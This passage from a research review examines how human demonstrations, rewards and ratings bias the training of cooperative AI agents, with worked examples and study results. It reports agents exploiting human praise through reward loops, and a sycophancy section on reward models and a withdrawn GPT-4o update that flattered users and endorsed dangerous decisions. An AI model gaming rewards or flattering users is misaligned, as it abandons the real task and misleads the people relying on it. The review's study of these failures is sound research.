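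Trusting earns the first player more points on average only if the chance of a fair response is above 30/70, or about 43%, so that player may hold back just because they doubt the partner. The second player has no such doubt, so one who takes the 100 points from a machine but would have shared with a person is exploiting the machine.

The other game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection, but each can gain by defecting against a partner who cooperates.

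Karpus and colleagues recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people from an earlier American study. Each person played one game once, with either a human or an AI. The researchers told those playing with an AI that it was being developed to reason much as humans do. The Americans cooperated significantly less with the AI than with people. The Japanese participants cooperated with both at similar levels, which the researchers had not predicted. The Americans also felt bad about exploiting a human but not a machine, while the Japanese participants felt much the same about exploiting either.

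So the tendency to exploit machines may not be universal, and a human model built from American players could misrepresent Japanese ones. But the researchers aimed for only about 100 Japanese participants in each role with each type of partner. At that size, the margin of error on a difference in cooperation is up to 14 percentage points, so they could have missed a modest gap in any one role.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,905 people played in five games, either with another participant or with ChatGPT deciding for that participant. A real person always received the partner's winnings, so playing unfairly against ChatGPT still took money from someone. The table shows the average choices.

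| Game | Measure | With a human | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Chose to trust | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game | Picked the most common option | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | Average offer | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game, responder | Lowest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |

The last row removes much of the apparent conflict with the 2023 study. Treiman and colleagues' participants played only as responders, the role in which Dvorak and colleagues found the smallest difference. That difference was 0.05, or 0.03 standard deviations (the standard deviation is about 1.5), and an experiment with 213 people would almost certainly miss it.

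Most earlier laboratory studies found that responders accept more unfair offers from a machine than from a person, but one found the opposite. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their participants, who played online and saw only a silhouette, may have reacted less strongly to a human proposer than people who met one. Norms may also vary with the type of partner. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), which covers 2,658 people in Britain and the United States, participants judged it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a human.

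Another possible reason is who receives the machine's earnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* describes an experiment in which the earnings went to the machine's programmer, to another participant, to the machine itself or to no one, and one group wasn't told. If participants in different studies make different assumptions about who gets the money, they are responding to different situations even though they are all playing with an AI.

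The coordination game is the most relevant row for cooperative agents, because the players want to match and neither can gain by exploiting the other. Yet people were 9 percentage points less likely to pick the most common option when they knew that ChatGPT was choosing for their partner. Across all the games, the loss was greater among people who found the AI's decisions hard to predict. If a similar effect occurs in a common-payoff game such as Overcooked, participants would coordinate worse with an agent because it is an agent, however well it plays. A behaviour clone built from recordings of human pairs would then learn how people act with other people, although the agent will meet people who know they are playing with a machine.

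Hiding the partner's identity seems to prevent the drop. Participants who didn't know whether they faced a human or ChatGPT behaved much as they did with a known human, even though they expected others to hand decisions to the AI. On Dvorak and colleagues' index of how much participants' choices contribute to payoffs, choices made without knowing the partner's identity averaged 0.71, compared with 0.69 for choices aimed at a human and 0.65 for choices aimed at ChatGPT. Researchers could hide an agent's identity to collect more natural play, but if they also test it that way, they may overestimate how well it will do once people know it is an AI.

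The reaction can also carry over to the next partner. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two experiments with 4,171 people in total. Participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a human. The partner was always a simple program, so only the description differed. Participants then played with a new partner who really was human.

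In the first experiment, the odds of cooperating with a supposed bot were 0.35 times the odds with a supposed human. At that ratio, someone who would cooperate with a human 60% of the time would cooperate with a bot about 34% of the time. People who had just played with a bot also cooperated less with the human who followed. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times those of people who had started with a supposed human.

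Participants also cooperated more with their next partner after playing with a program that copied their previous move than after playing with one that acted at random. Over the rounds, people became more willing to cooperate with a bot that always defected than with a supposed human who did the same. Harrell and Traeger suggest that some may have been trying to "game" the bot, in which case they were testing it instead of cooperating with it. When one person plays with several agents in a row, as in many Overcooked studies, randomising the order spreads these after-effects evenly across the agents but doesn't remove them.

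### An error or a message

Whether the shift in the ultimatum game counts as an error depends on what the AI is for. Suppose an AI proposer is meant to keep as much of the $10 as it can, and people who know nothing about training accept $4 in 90% of cases and $3 in 80%. The AI keeps an average of 0.9 × 6 = $5.40 if it offers $4 and 0.8 × 7 = $5.60 if it offers $3, so it should offer $3. Now suppose it learns from trainers who accept $3 only 70% of the time. It will estimate that offering $3 earns 0.7 × 7 = $4.90 on average, and will offer $4 instead.

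When this AI plays with the general public, it earns 20 cents less per round than it could have, while responders earn $3.60 on average instead of $2.40. The trainers would consider this a success, even though the AI's owner would consider their training data biased.

Treiman told the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, whose article GovTech republished, that people who knew they were training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully. In a city like St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that had learned only from careful driving might be more dangerous. The trainers' driving would be a misleading guide to what other drivers do, though it might still be good evidence of how the trainers think a car should drive.

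If people change their behaviour to send a message about values, the change should depend on what the AI will do and whom it will affect. The evidence is mixed. People who read how their data would be used changed their behaviour, and people who skipped the explanation didn't, which fits this idea. But participants rejected offers at the same rate whether they, other people or apparently nobody would meet the AI, and the change in behaviour continued after the AI had stopped learning. That looks more like a reaction to being reminded of fairness, though people could also be applying a principle regardless of consequences. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

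The small stakes are a reasonable objection to generalising from these results. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is involved, so an effect that survived a cost of a few cents might have disappeared at a cost of a few dollars. This matters most for demonstrators whose pay depends on their score, because they lose money whenever they play to teach instead of to win. It matters less for raters on a fixed wage, who lose nothing by giving the answer they think an AI ought to learn. For them, the laboratory stakes may even be too high.

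The reliance on one game is a more serious limitation. The ultimatum game has a widely shared idea of fairness and an obvious way to enforce it. Common-payoff games such as Overcooked have neither, since no player can make an unfair offer. Demonstrators who know that an AI will copy them might instead play more tidily, stick to one route or avoid shortcuts they consider rude, but the ultimatum-game experiments can't show whether they do. Participants also had to guess how the AI would learn from them. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would become more punitive if they heard that the AI was trying to maximise its own reward.

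A team can measure the shift in its own task by telling a random half of its participants about the training and comparing the two halves. The other half's play can serve purely as a baseline, without being used for training. The team needs about 120 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.36, and about 33 per group for a difference of 0.69. It still has to decide which group's behaviour the agent should learn.

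## Bias in the rewards, ratings and advice people give

People who know that they are training an AI may change their behaviour to teach it fairness. But even people who only want to tell an agent how well it is doing can mislead it, because the learning algorithm interprets every reward by a fixed rule that doesn't match how people use rewards. Many people deviate from the rule in the same direction, so collecting more feedback doesn't solve the problem.

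### Praise for progress

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns the intended task only if no other behavior earns more reward than completing it. Programmers who write reward functions know this and check for it, but most people who praise an agent do neither.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. At any moment, the teacher could drag the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1. On average, 69.8% of a teacher's rewards were positive. Most teachers already gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie could do the task, so the robot's improvement doesn't explain the high share of positive rewards. Some teachers said they believed the robot would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that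 people may have stopped criticizing because criticism had no visible effect at first.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked at 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten lines per game, but their teachers still gave more positive than negative reward.

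For example, suppose a robot cook has to carry a soup to the serving counter, and the trial ends when it delivers. The teacher gives 1 point for each step towards the counter, takes away half a point for each step back and gives 5 points for the delivery. Just before delivering, the cook can step back and then forward again to gain half a point, with the 5 points still available. If it values all future rewards equally, another round trip always increases its total, so it never delivers the soup.

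Most agents value later rewards less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Delivering at once is worth 5, while making one round trip first is worth:

−0.5 + γ + 5γ²

With γ = 0.9, this is 4.45, so the agent delivers. With γ = 0.99, it is 5.39, so the agent steps back, and it will make the same choice every time it returns. The agent's choice changes at a γ of about 0.954. The teacher could prevent the loop by deducting a full point for a step back, but would need to do the same for every other loop in the kitchen.

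Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. They trained new agents on models of the rewards that 19 people had given in the car task, using various discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, all 19 agents performed as badly as possible, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. In a second experiment, people taught an agent in real time to find its way through a grid, and 86.6% of them created at least one positive circuit.

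Some teachers noticed the problem and adapted. In the live experiment, most people whose agents had a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more criticism than praise, so the tendency to praise more than criticise depends partly on how the agent responds. The added criticism often wasn't enough, and agents with a high γ still reached the goal less often. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people trained virtual dogs to follow a path. Some dogs were programmed to maximise reward, and these walked back along the path to earn the same praise again, which people kept giving.

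Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to communicate that an action is right, and don't intend it as a reward for the learner to maximize. If so, the teacher has made no mistake, and the fault lies in an algorithm that tries to maximize praise. An algorithm that considers only the immediate reward (γ = 0) avoids the loops, but then the teacher has to guide every step and can't just reward the goal.

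The problem also shrinks if the task continues after the robot reaches the goal. Suppose the robot cook returns to a point three actions from the next delivery. Delivering then earns 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 points every three actions, far more than the half point it earns every two actions by going back and forth. Knox and Stone found that agents generally did well in a continuing version of the grid task for any γ below 1. A timed round of Overcooked, in which the cooks make one soup after another, already has this form. However, agents that mostly updated their estimates for nearby positions still had trouble with excess praise, because they could settle into a loop before learning what lay further away.

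### Rewards for the next action and late rewards

The algorithm in the cake experiment credited each reward to what Sophie had just done, but the teachers often had her next action in mind. They could click on an object to attach a reward to it. The instructions described these object rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 teachers praised the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which could only be a suggestion to use it. Eight teachers gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the last object Sophie had used.

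The algorithm ignored which object the teacher had clicked. If a teacher praised the bowl just after Sophie put down the eggs, the algorithm would learn that putting down the eggs was good. Many teachers stopped giving object rewards when the rewards seemed to have no effect. Of the 18 teachers, 17 still taught the task successfully, so misplaced advice didn't prevent learning, at least with a single agent in a simple kitchen. The experiment had no comparison group whose object rewards were interpreted as intended, so it doesn't show how much longer teaching took because of the misinterpretation.

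Feedback on past actions has the opposite problem of arriving late, because people take time to react. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a teacher's response would arrive about 6 to 24 actions late. In a kitchen game with five steps a second, the delay would be one to four steps, and a cook praised for adding an onion might already be walking away from the pot. Because the delay always shifts rewards to later actions, averaging over many rewards would not remove the error, and the agent would learn to value whatever tends to follow a good action.

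Knox and Stone's TAMER, a framework for learning from human reward, spreads each reward over several recent actions. An action gets a larger share if a person is more likely to take that long to react to it. This corrects for the average delay, but neighbouring actions still get part of the credit. It also increases the error when a teacher praises the bowl to suggest the next action, because TAMER credits actions from before the praise, which are even further from the one the teacher meant.

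### Judging improvement instead of the action

TAMER also assumes that an action deserves the same reward no matter how good the agent has become. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by having people train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed examples. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

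The dog's moves were fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, it took a bad, alright or good route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same alright route, a safe but unnecessarily long detour. The table shows how people responded to the first step of that round.

| Route in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (through the green squares) | 9.8 | 24 |
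| Alright (safe detour) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (shortest safe route) | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad before and punish it otherwise. The first group differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01). A reward model trained on equal numbers of people from the first and last groups would estimate the step's value at about −0.5, which is almost exactly neutral, although few participants may have considered the step neutral.

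MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people judge an action by how much better or worse it is than the agent's current behaviour, and their algorithm, COACH, is based on this idea. The idea fits the first and last rows but not the middle one. A dog that had always taken the detour was doing no better or worse than usual, so its feedback should have been close to zero, but it was clearly negative. Perhaps people lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's history, but exactly how it does so remains uncertain.

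Teachers who praise an agent less as it improves can even make it forget what it has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a robot that used the learning algorithm TAMER. They gave it many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it only one reward because it no longer needed much encouragement. The robot then moved forward, because TAMER had used the single reward to lower its estimate of the value of staying still, and that estimate was now below the value of moving.

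The same problem can affect ratings of cooperative agents. A rater may score a mediocre game higher after watching several very poor games than after watching several excellent ones. Researchers who combine ratings from different stages of training are therefore mixing different scales.

### Blaming the wrong team member

When a team fails, a rater also has to decide who was responsible. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval strategy game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. The participant had five aircraft to use over seven minutes. Each minute, an AI advisor called DefenseAI recommended how many to send to protect the participant's carrier, and another called OffenseAI recommended how many to send against the enemy's. The participant then had 30 seconds to decide. The screen showed a running score, but the effects of one decision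 mixed with those of the next.

Neither advisor was fully reliable. DefenseAI tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, while the players who scored best sent them later and a few at a time. The timing of the attack mattered less, so after a bad game a player had more to gain by changing the defence.

The analysis covered 26 people, who each played six games. After bad games, many kept their defence strategy but postponed their attack. The relation between the timing of the attack and later transitions differed significantly between good and bad games (χ²(1) = 9.18, p = 0.002). Losses of 4 points or more also led players to adopt more cautious strategies overall than large wins did (p = 0.043), but the difference wasn't significant with a threshold of 1 point (p = 0.135).

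The evidence for misplaced blame is weaker than the first p-value suggests. The published coefficients and standard errors imply that the main comparison included only 11 transitions from an early attack after a bad game and two from a late one. The model also appears to compare numbers of transitions without adjusting for how many players started with each strategy. OffenseAI recommended attacking early, so there may have been more early attackers to begin with.

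Postponing an attack also keeps aircraft available for defence, so players who did it may have been trying to fix the right problem. Parakh and Feigh asked participants how much they trusted each advisor and whether it had given bad advice, but they haven't analysed the answers. They inferred blame from changes in play and identified the best defence from the scores in their own data. The results support the claim that people often corrected the less important decision, but they are weaker evidence of which advisor people held responsible.

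The same mistake would matter if the participants had been training the advisors. Suppose agent A causes 80 of a team's 100 failures and agent B causes 20, and after each failure a rater takes a point from the agent that seems responsible. If the rater is right 60% of the time, A loses 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 points and B loses 44, although A caused four times as many failures. A rater who is right half the time punishes both equally. One who always blames B gives A no penalty to learn from and pushes B away from behaviour that was mostly fine. In common-payoff games nobody has to assign blame, but each agent has to work out its own contribution, which takes many more games.

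### When people prefer a lower-scoring partner

Raters can also judge an agent as a partner rather than judge its separate actions. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), agents that learned Hanabi by self-play had overtaken agents that follow hand-written rules, but people still considered the rule-based agents better teammates. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) cites a 2021 Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues as evidence that people can strongly prefer one of two partners even when both achieve similar results.

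To find out what such preferences depend on, McKee and colleagues had 501 people play the game Coins in three studies. Two players, each with their own colour, collect coins in a small room. In the original version, a player gets 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. The researchers trained some agents only on their own reward and others on their partner's reward as well. They made one agent of each kind clumsy by replacing half its actions.

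In the first study, 101 people rated each partner's warmth and competence and said which partners they preferred. Differences in the participant's own score explained about 36% of the variation in preferences, while the two ratings explained 44%. The second study added 2 points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points, and there the score differences explained 21% and the ratings 50%. People preferred partners they considered warm and, more surprisingly, tended in both studies to prefer partners they considered less competent.

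The rules of Coins may explain participants' dislike of competence, since a skilful selfish partner takes more of the other player's coins than a clumsy one. Participants did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful one. In a common-payoff game, a partner's skill helps both players, so people may not dislike it there.

Mayer and colleagues found a similar split between team scores and people's preferences in a game where both players worked for a shared score. One of their five agents, called Ignorant, planned its own best route through the moving targets without considering which target the person was chasing. When there were at most five targets, teams with this agent had the highest average score, but people chose it in only 20% of comparisons. Teams with an agent called Omit, which left alone any target the person was about to catch, scored nearly as well, and people chose it in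 65% of comparisons. With up to 15 targets, Omit's teams scored at least as well as Ignorant's, and people again preferred Omit (62% against 23%).

Neither the person's own score nor the agent's had a clear effect on these choices. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and when targets were scarce, they disliked agents that stole the ones they were chasing. Scores and other records of play predicted 62% of choices correctly, while questionnaire answers predicted more than 80%. But participants filled in the questionnaire shortly before choosing, so its answers were better predictors partly because they recorded the same opinion as the choices.

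Whether these preferences are biased depends on what the researchers want to measure. Mayer and colleagues told participants that the goal was a high team score and showed the score on the screen, but paid everyone the same. When targets were scarce, the agent with the best results came last in participants' preferences, so their choices were a badly biased measure of team performance, though they may have accurately reflected which partner people wanted. The score doesn't include the annoyance of losing a target or the satisfaction of making a real contribution. These feelings matter more for an agent that people are free to stop using than for one that helps a rescue team find survivors.

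People's preference for a deferential agent depended on how many targets were available. Mayer and colleagues' Bottom-Feeder agent left the valuable targets to the person and collected the low-value ones. It was the most popular agent when targets were scarce, at 67%, but its share fell to 44% when targets were plentiful and collecting low-value ones wasted opportunities. An agent trained only on preferences from the scarce setting might learn to defer in every setting.

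In McKee and colleagues' third study, 301 people played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone, knowing that they would earn money for their points. Warmth again predicted the choice better than score did, while competence had no significant effect. This suggests that the preference for warm partners isn't just politeness when answering a questionnaire. The study doesn't show how much money people would give up for a warm partner, because the warmer agents also left them more coins.

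Another check is to keep the agent's play the same and change only its name or description, as Harrell and Traeger did with their bot and human labels. If the ratings change, the difference can't be due to how well the agent cooperates.

A preference for agreement is more clearly a bias when answers can be checked against the facts. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view to a truthful one, and that reward models trained on such ratings did the same. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed dangerous decisions. OpenAI partly attributed this behaviour to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026)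 showed mathematically how training can amplify a bias towards agreement in the ratings. Similarly, if a cooperative agent's human partner also rates it, the agent may get a better rating for going along with a bad plan than for objecting, even though objecting would have raised the team's score.

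## Inconsistency within one person and between people

Participants' data are inconsistent as well as biased. The calculations so far have treated this inconsistency as either random error or lasting differences between people, but it also arises when participants learn or change their minds. More data affects each of these sources differently.

### Four sources

Suppose a recording of Coordination Ring shows a cook going clockwise, and a later one shows a cook going anticlockwise in the same situation. The player may have pressed the wrong key, or picked a direction at random because both seemed equally good. They may have since learned that anticlockwise is quicker, or they may now want something else, such as staying out of the partner's way. The second recording may also come from another player, who always goes anticlockwise.

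| Source | Effect of more answers from the same person | Effect of more people |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and random choice | Averages them out | Averages them out |
| Learning during the session | Mixes early and late behaviour | Leaves any shared trend in place |
| Real change of preference | Mixes old and new preferences | Cancels only changes in opposite directions |
| Stable differences between people | Doesn't cancel them | Averages them out, but the average may describe nobody |

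Collecting more answers doesn't remove all the error caused by random mistakes. If a participant prefers A but picks B by mistake 10% of the time, enough answers will show that they prefer A. But they will still pick A only 90% of the time, however many answers they give, and a model that treats this frequency as the strength of the preference will underestimate it.

### Asking the same person twice

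Exactly the same position rarely recurs in a live game, so the clearest measurements of one person's inconsistency come from questionnaires. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order.

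The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people. Almost everyone agreed on three of the repeated questions, and people gave their own usual answer to these at least 99% of the time on average. The other three questions divided the participants, who gave their own usual answer 86% to 88% of the time.

Much of this variation looks like random choice between close options, because people were least consistent when the weights they seemed to give each detail made the two patients nearly equal. Wrong clicks explain little of it, since participants had to confirm every choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste doesn't explain it either, because unusual answers to the divisive questions took longer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case).

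*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) used a similar design with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. About a thousand others dropped out or failed attention checks, so these figures probably describe unusually careful participants.

Studies that ask only twice report how often the two answers match. If a person gives their usual answer with probability s, independently each time, then:

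chance that two answers match = s² + (1 − s)²

If a person gives their usual answer with probability s, independently each time, they give the same answer twice with probability s² + (1 − s)², which is about 76% for s = 0.86. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, where one reply in each pair drew on personal information about them, and repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of cases, which corresponds to an s of 0.80. With that s, even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be correct for only 80% of new answers.

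Strong preferences held up in 74% of 46 repeated comparisons and slight ones in 59% of 29, a gap that chance alone could produce. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the opposite preference.

People can also be inconsistent in their numerical ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of the kind companies use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements. In the first, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. The average is 53, but it may not reflect any opinion the person holds.

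The second dataset contains ratings of how harmful requests are. When people rated a reworded version of a request they had already rated, their two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. The paper also reports an overall rate of 36% for this dataset, but that is a poor measure of inconsistency because it includes pairs of requests that differed in meaning.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such inconsistency skews results in one direction, so it won't average out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale may partly explain the gap in scores, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

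### Noise or a change of mind

A changed answer alone doesn't show why a person changed it, so Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes in people's reasoning by fitting a model to each session's answers. They then checked how often two models chose the same patient across all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person made the same choice in about 80% of pairs, compared with about 73% for models of different people.

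For comparison, the researchers simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule. Models of two sessions from such a participant still agreed on only 89% of pairs, so roughly half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions may come from fitting each model to only 60 answers. The models compared between people were each fitted to all of a person's sessions and were probably more precise, so the gap between 80% and 73% may understate how much people differ.

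Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a rank correlation of −0.12). Equally strong noise in every session wouldn't produce this pattern. Many participants also came to rely on fewer of the patients' details. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers more reliable, or they may have worked out what they thought, which would make the later ones more reliable. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and suggest asking people for their reasons.

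A person's standards can also drift over months. One rater in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) rescored some images after six months. Most scores that changed moved by only one level, but the rater had become more critical of how the images represented the community. If this person had rated two equally good agents six months apart, the second would probably have received lower scores.

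### Disagreement between raters

Some disagreement between raters comes from unclear instructions. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), three experts judged whether each of a model's answers was correct, and clearer instructions raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 61% to 75%. At least two of three raters always agree on a yes-or-no question, so the average agreement between two raters rose from 74% to 83%, which means disagreement fell by more than a third.

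Detailed criteria don't remove all disagreement between raters. A small group of PhD students compared outputs for *Omni-Reward* (2025) using criteria written for each case. *Omni-Reward* still dropped 15% of the samples because the raters couldn't reach a consensus. The reported Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Dropping disputed cases makes a dataset look more consistent than the people who produced it. It may also leave reward models with few such cases to learn from. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that scores from reward models and AI judges match average human ratings less well where people disagree, and suggests that this is because the models train mostly on examples with more agreement.

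*Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that the usual method of fitting a reward model treats differences between people as noise around one true preference. Some of these differences are noise, since two raters with identical preferences who each make their usual choice 80% of the time will still disagree in 32% of cases. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read two competing answers and found that those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the answers. This suggests that disagreement comes from indecision as well as differences in taste. To separate the two, researchers need several raters and repeated judgments from each.

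### How cooperative people are

Repeated games also show both stable differences and change. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* uses data from more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States and finds that people's willingness to cooperate is stable across settings and over time. But *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) finds large changes within a single session.

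In one experiment, 134 participants played ten rounds of a game related to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each time. Players could transfer 0, 50 or 100 tokens, and the partner received three times the amount. In every round, each player stated how they would respond to each possible transfer. Only 26% kept the same set of responses in all ten rounds.

Among people who began by matching whatever their partner gave, 30% still did so most often in the last five rounds. Among those who began by giving nothing whatever their partner did, 77% still gave nothing. Most changes were towards giving nothing, so a model of human behaviour built from first-round answers would predict too much cooperation in later rounds.

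Both findings could be true if most people give less as they gain experience but those who were more generous at the start still give more than the rest. A population can also look stable while its members change. Andreozzi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the mix of cooperative types hardly changed over five months, although nearly half the participants changed type at least once.

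Averaging a person's choices over several sessions doesn't always reveal a steadier underlying trait. In *Variability in repeated economic games*, people's willingness to trust a partner varied over ten sessions in 20 days. Their ten-session average tracked their self-reported trust no more closely than their first session did. If the variation had been pure noise, the average should have tracked it better. However, each session already combined decisions about several partners, which may have averaged out much of the noise.

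### Learning during play

Overcooked players change how they play as they gain experience. About half the participants in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) described themselves as new to the game, and their scores rose with the number of trials. A clone trained on all the trials would learn a blend of beginner and experienced play.

People can change how they play without changing the score much. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, 23 people played 20 episodes in Cramped Room with an agent that never changed. The average score stayed about the same, probably because the agent could do most of the work alone. But the people gradually took over more of the deliveries and left more of the onions to the agent. Recordings of the first and last episodes would therefore show different divisions of labour with almost the same score.

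People also adapt to the agent they play with. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their self-play agents would usually go in only one direction around Coordination Ring and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The people in these recordings were responding to an inflexible partner, and they might play differently with a more flexible one.

Because a behaviour clone can't adapt like this, an agent trained with one can't learn that people will adjust to a consistent partner. The clone is also a poor partner for testing stubborn agents. Self-play agents performed closer to the other agents with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people worked out how to get good results from them, which the clone could not do.

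*CooT* randomised the order of the agents in its test with 36 people and eight episodes per agent. Randomising the order makes the test fairer, but it doesn't make early and late recordings interchangeable as training data.

### Different people, different agents

When an agent learns from a live partner, both change at once. In the tilting-tray experiment, Shafti and colleagues gave each of the seven participants a copy of the same partly trained agent. The average success rate rose over the 80 rounds and began to level off only near the end, so each agent was learning from a person who was still improving. Each agent trained on only the latest five rounds. This kept outdated play out of its training, but a short run of poor rounds could fill its entire memory.

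Afterwards, the researchers gave every agent the same 1.27 million combinations of ball position, tray angle and speed, and found that the agents' moves had diverged. The agents of two stronger players had changed most near the goal, where the starting agent moved too coarsely, while those of two weaker players had changed most around the barrier, where the starting agent was already good. In general, participants played better with an unfamiliar agent the more its moves resembled those of their own agent.

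No participant trained two agents, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the person and how much from chance in the learning process. Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents also differed from one another, even though they trained without people. The link between similarity and performance suggests that the person mattered, but seven participants are too few to measure how much.

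### When half pass on the left and half on the right

An invented example shows what happens when researchers pool data from people with different habits. A person and a robot walk towards each other in a corridor. Each chooses to keep to their own left or right before seeing what the other does, and they pass safely only if they make the same choice. Half of people always keep left, and the other half always keep right.

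A researcher records 100 people for ten meetings each and trains a behaviour clone that is given only the current meeting. The data contain 500 lefts and 500 rights in identical situations, so the best-fitting probability is 0.5 for each side. This is right for a first meeting with a stranger, but it implies that a given person will keep left ten times in a row with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The true probability is 1 in 2, because half of the people keep left in all ten meetings.

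The robot then learns a best response to this clone. Keeping left and keeping right each work half the time, so training favors neither, and the robot settles on one by chance, say left. When it meets real people, it passes half of them safely every time and collides with the other half every time.

The average score does not reveal the problem, because the simulation predicts five safe passes in ten meetings and real people also average five. But with the clone, 89% of ten-meeting runs would contain between three and seven safe passes, whereas every real person has either ten or none.

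A robot that remembers which side a person took at their first meeting can copy that side in later meetings. It then collides with each person at most once and averages 9.5 safe passes in ten. However, it can't learn to do this by training with the clone, because the clone's choices are independent from one meeting to the next, so remembering them earns no reward. To learn it, the robot needs simulated partners that each keep to one side across meetings, for instance from a human model with a separate variable for each person's style.

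Slips make a single past meeting a less reliable guide to which side a person will take. If people take the wrong side 10% of the time, a robot that always copies the first meeting passes safely in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of later meetings. A robot that follows the side the person has taken most often approaches 90% as the number of meetings grows.

Coordination Ring is the nearest real case, but coordination is easier there because the players can see each other move and Carroll and colleagues' participants had no fixed preference for either direction. The agent trained with a clone tended to follow the person's direction when it carried onions, so training on pooled data doesn't always produce a rigid agent. To deal with lasting differences between people, Carroll and colleagues suggest learning several human models and choosing the one that best fits the current partner during play.

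Real people may also change sides after a collision. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes this tendency with α, the probability that a person switches to the robot's choice. Suppose the person and the robot start on different sides of the corridor and the person may switch after each collision. A robot that never changes sides will collide 1/α times on average. A robot that always copies the person's last choice will collide 1/(1 − α) times on average, because the two collide again whenever both switch.

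When the probability α that the person switches is 0.25, the stubborn robot averages 4 collisions and the copying robot averages 1.3. When α is 0.75, the two averages swap. The guarantee of at most one collision therefore holds only for people who never adapt, and the robot should stay put if the person is more likely than not to switch.

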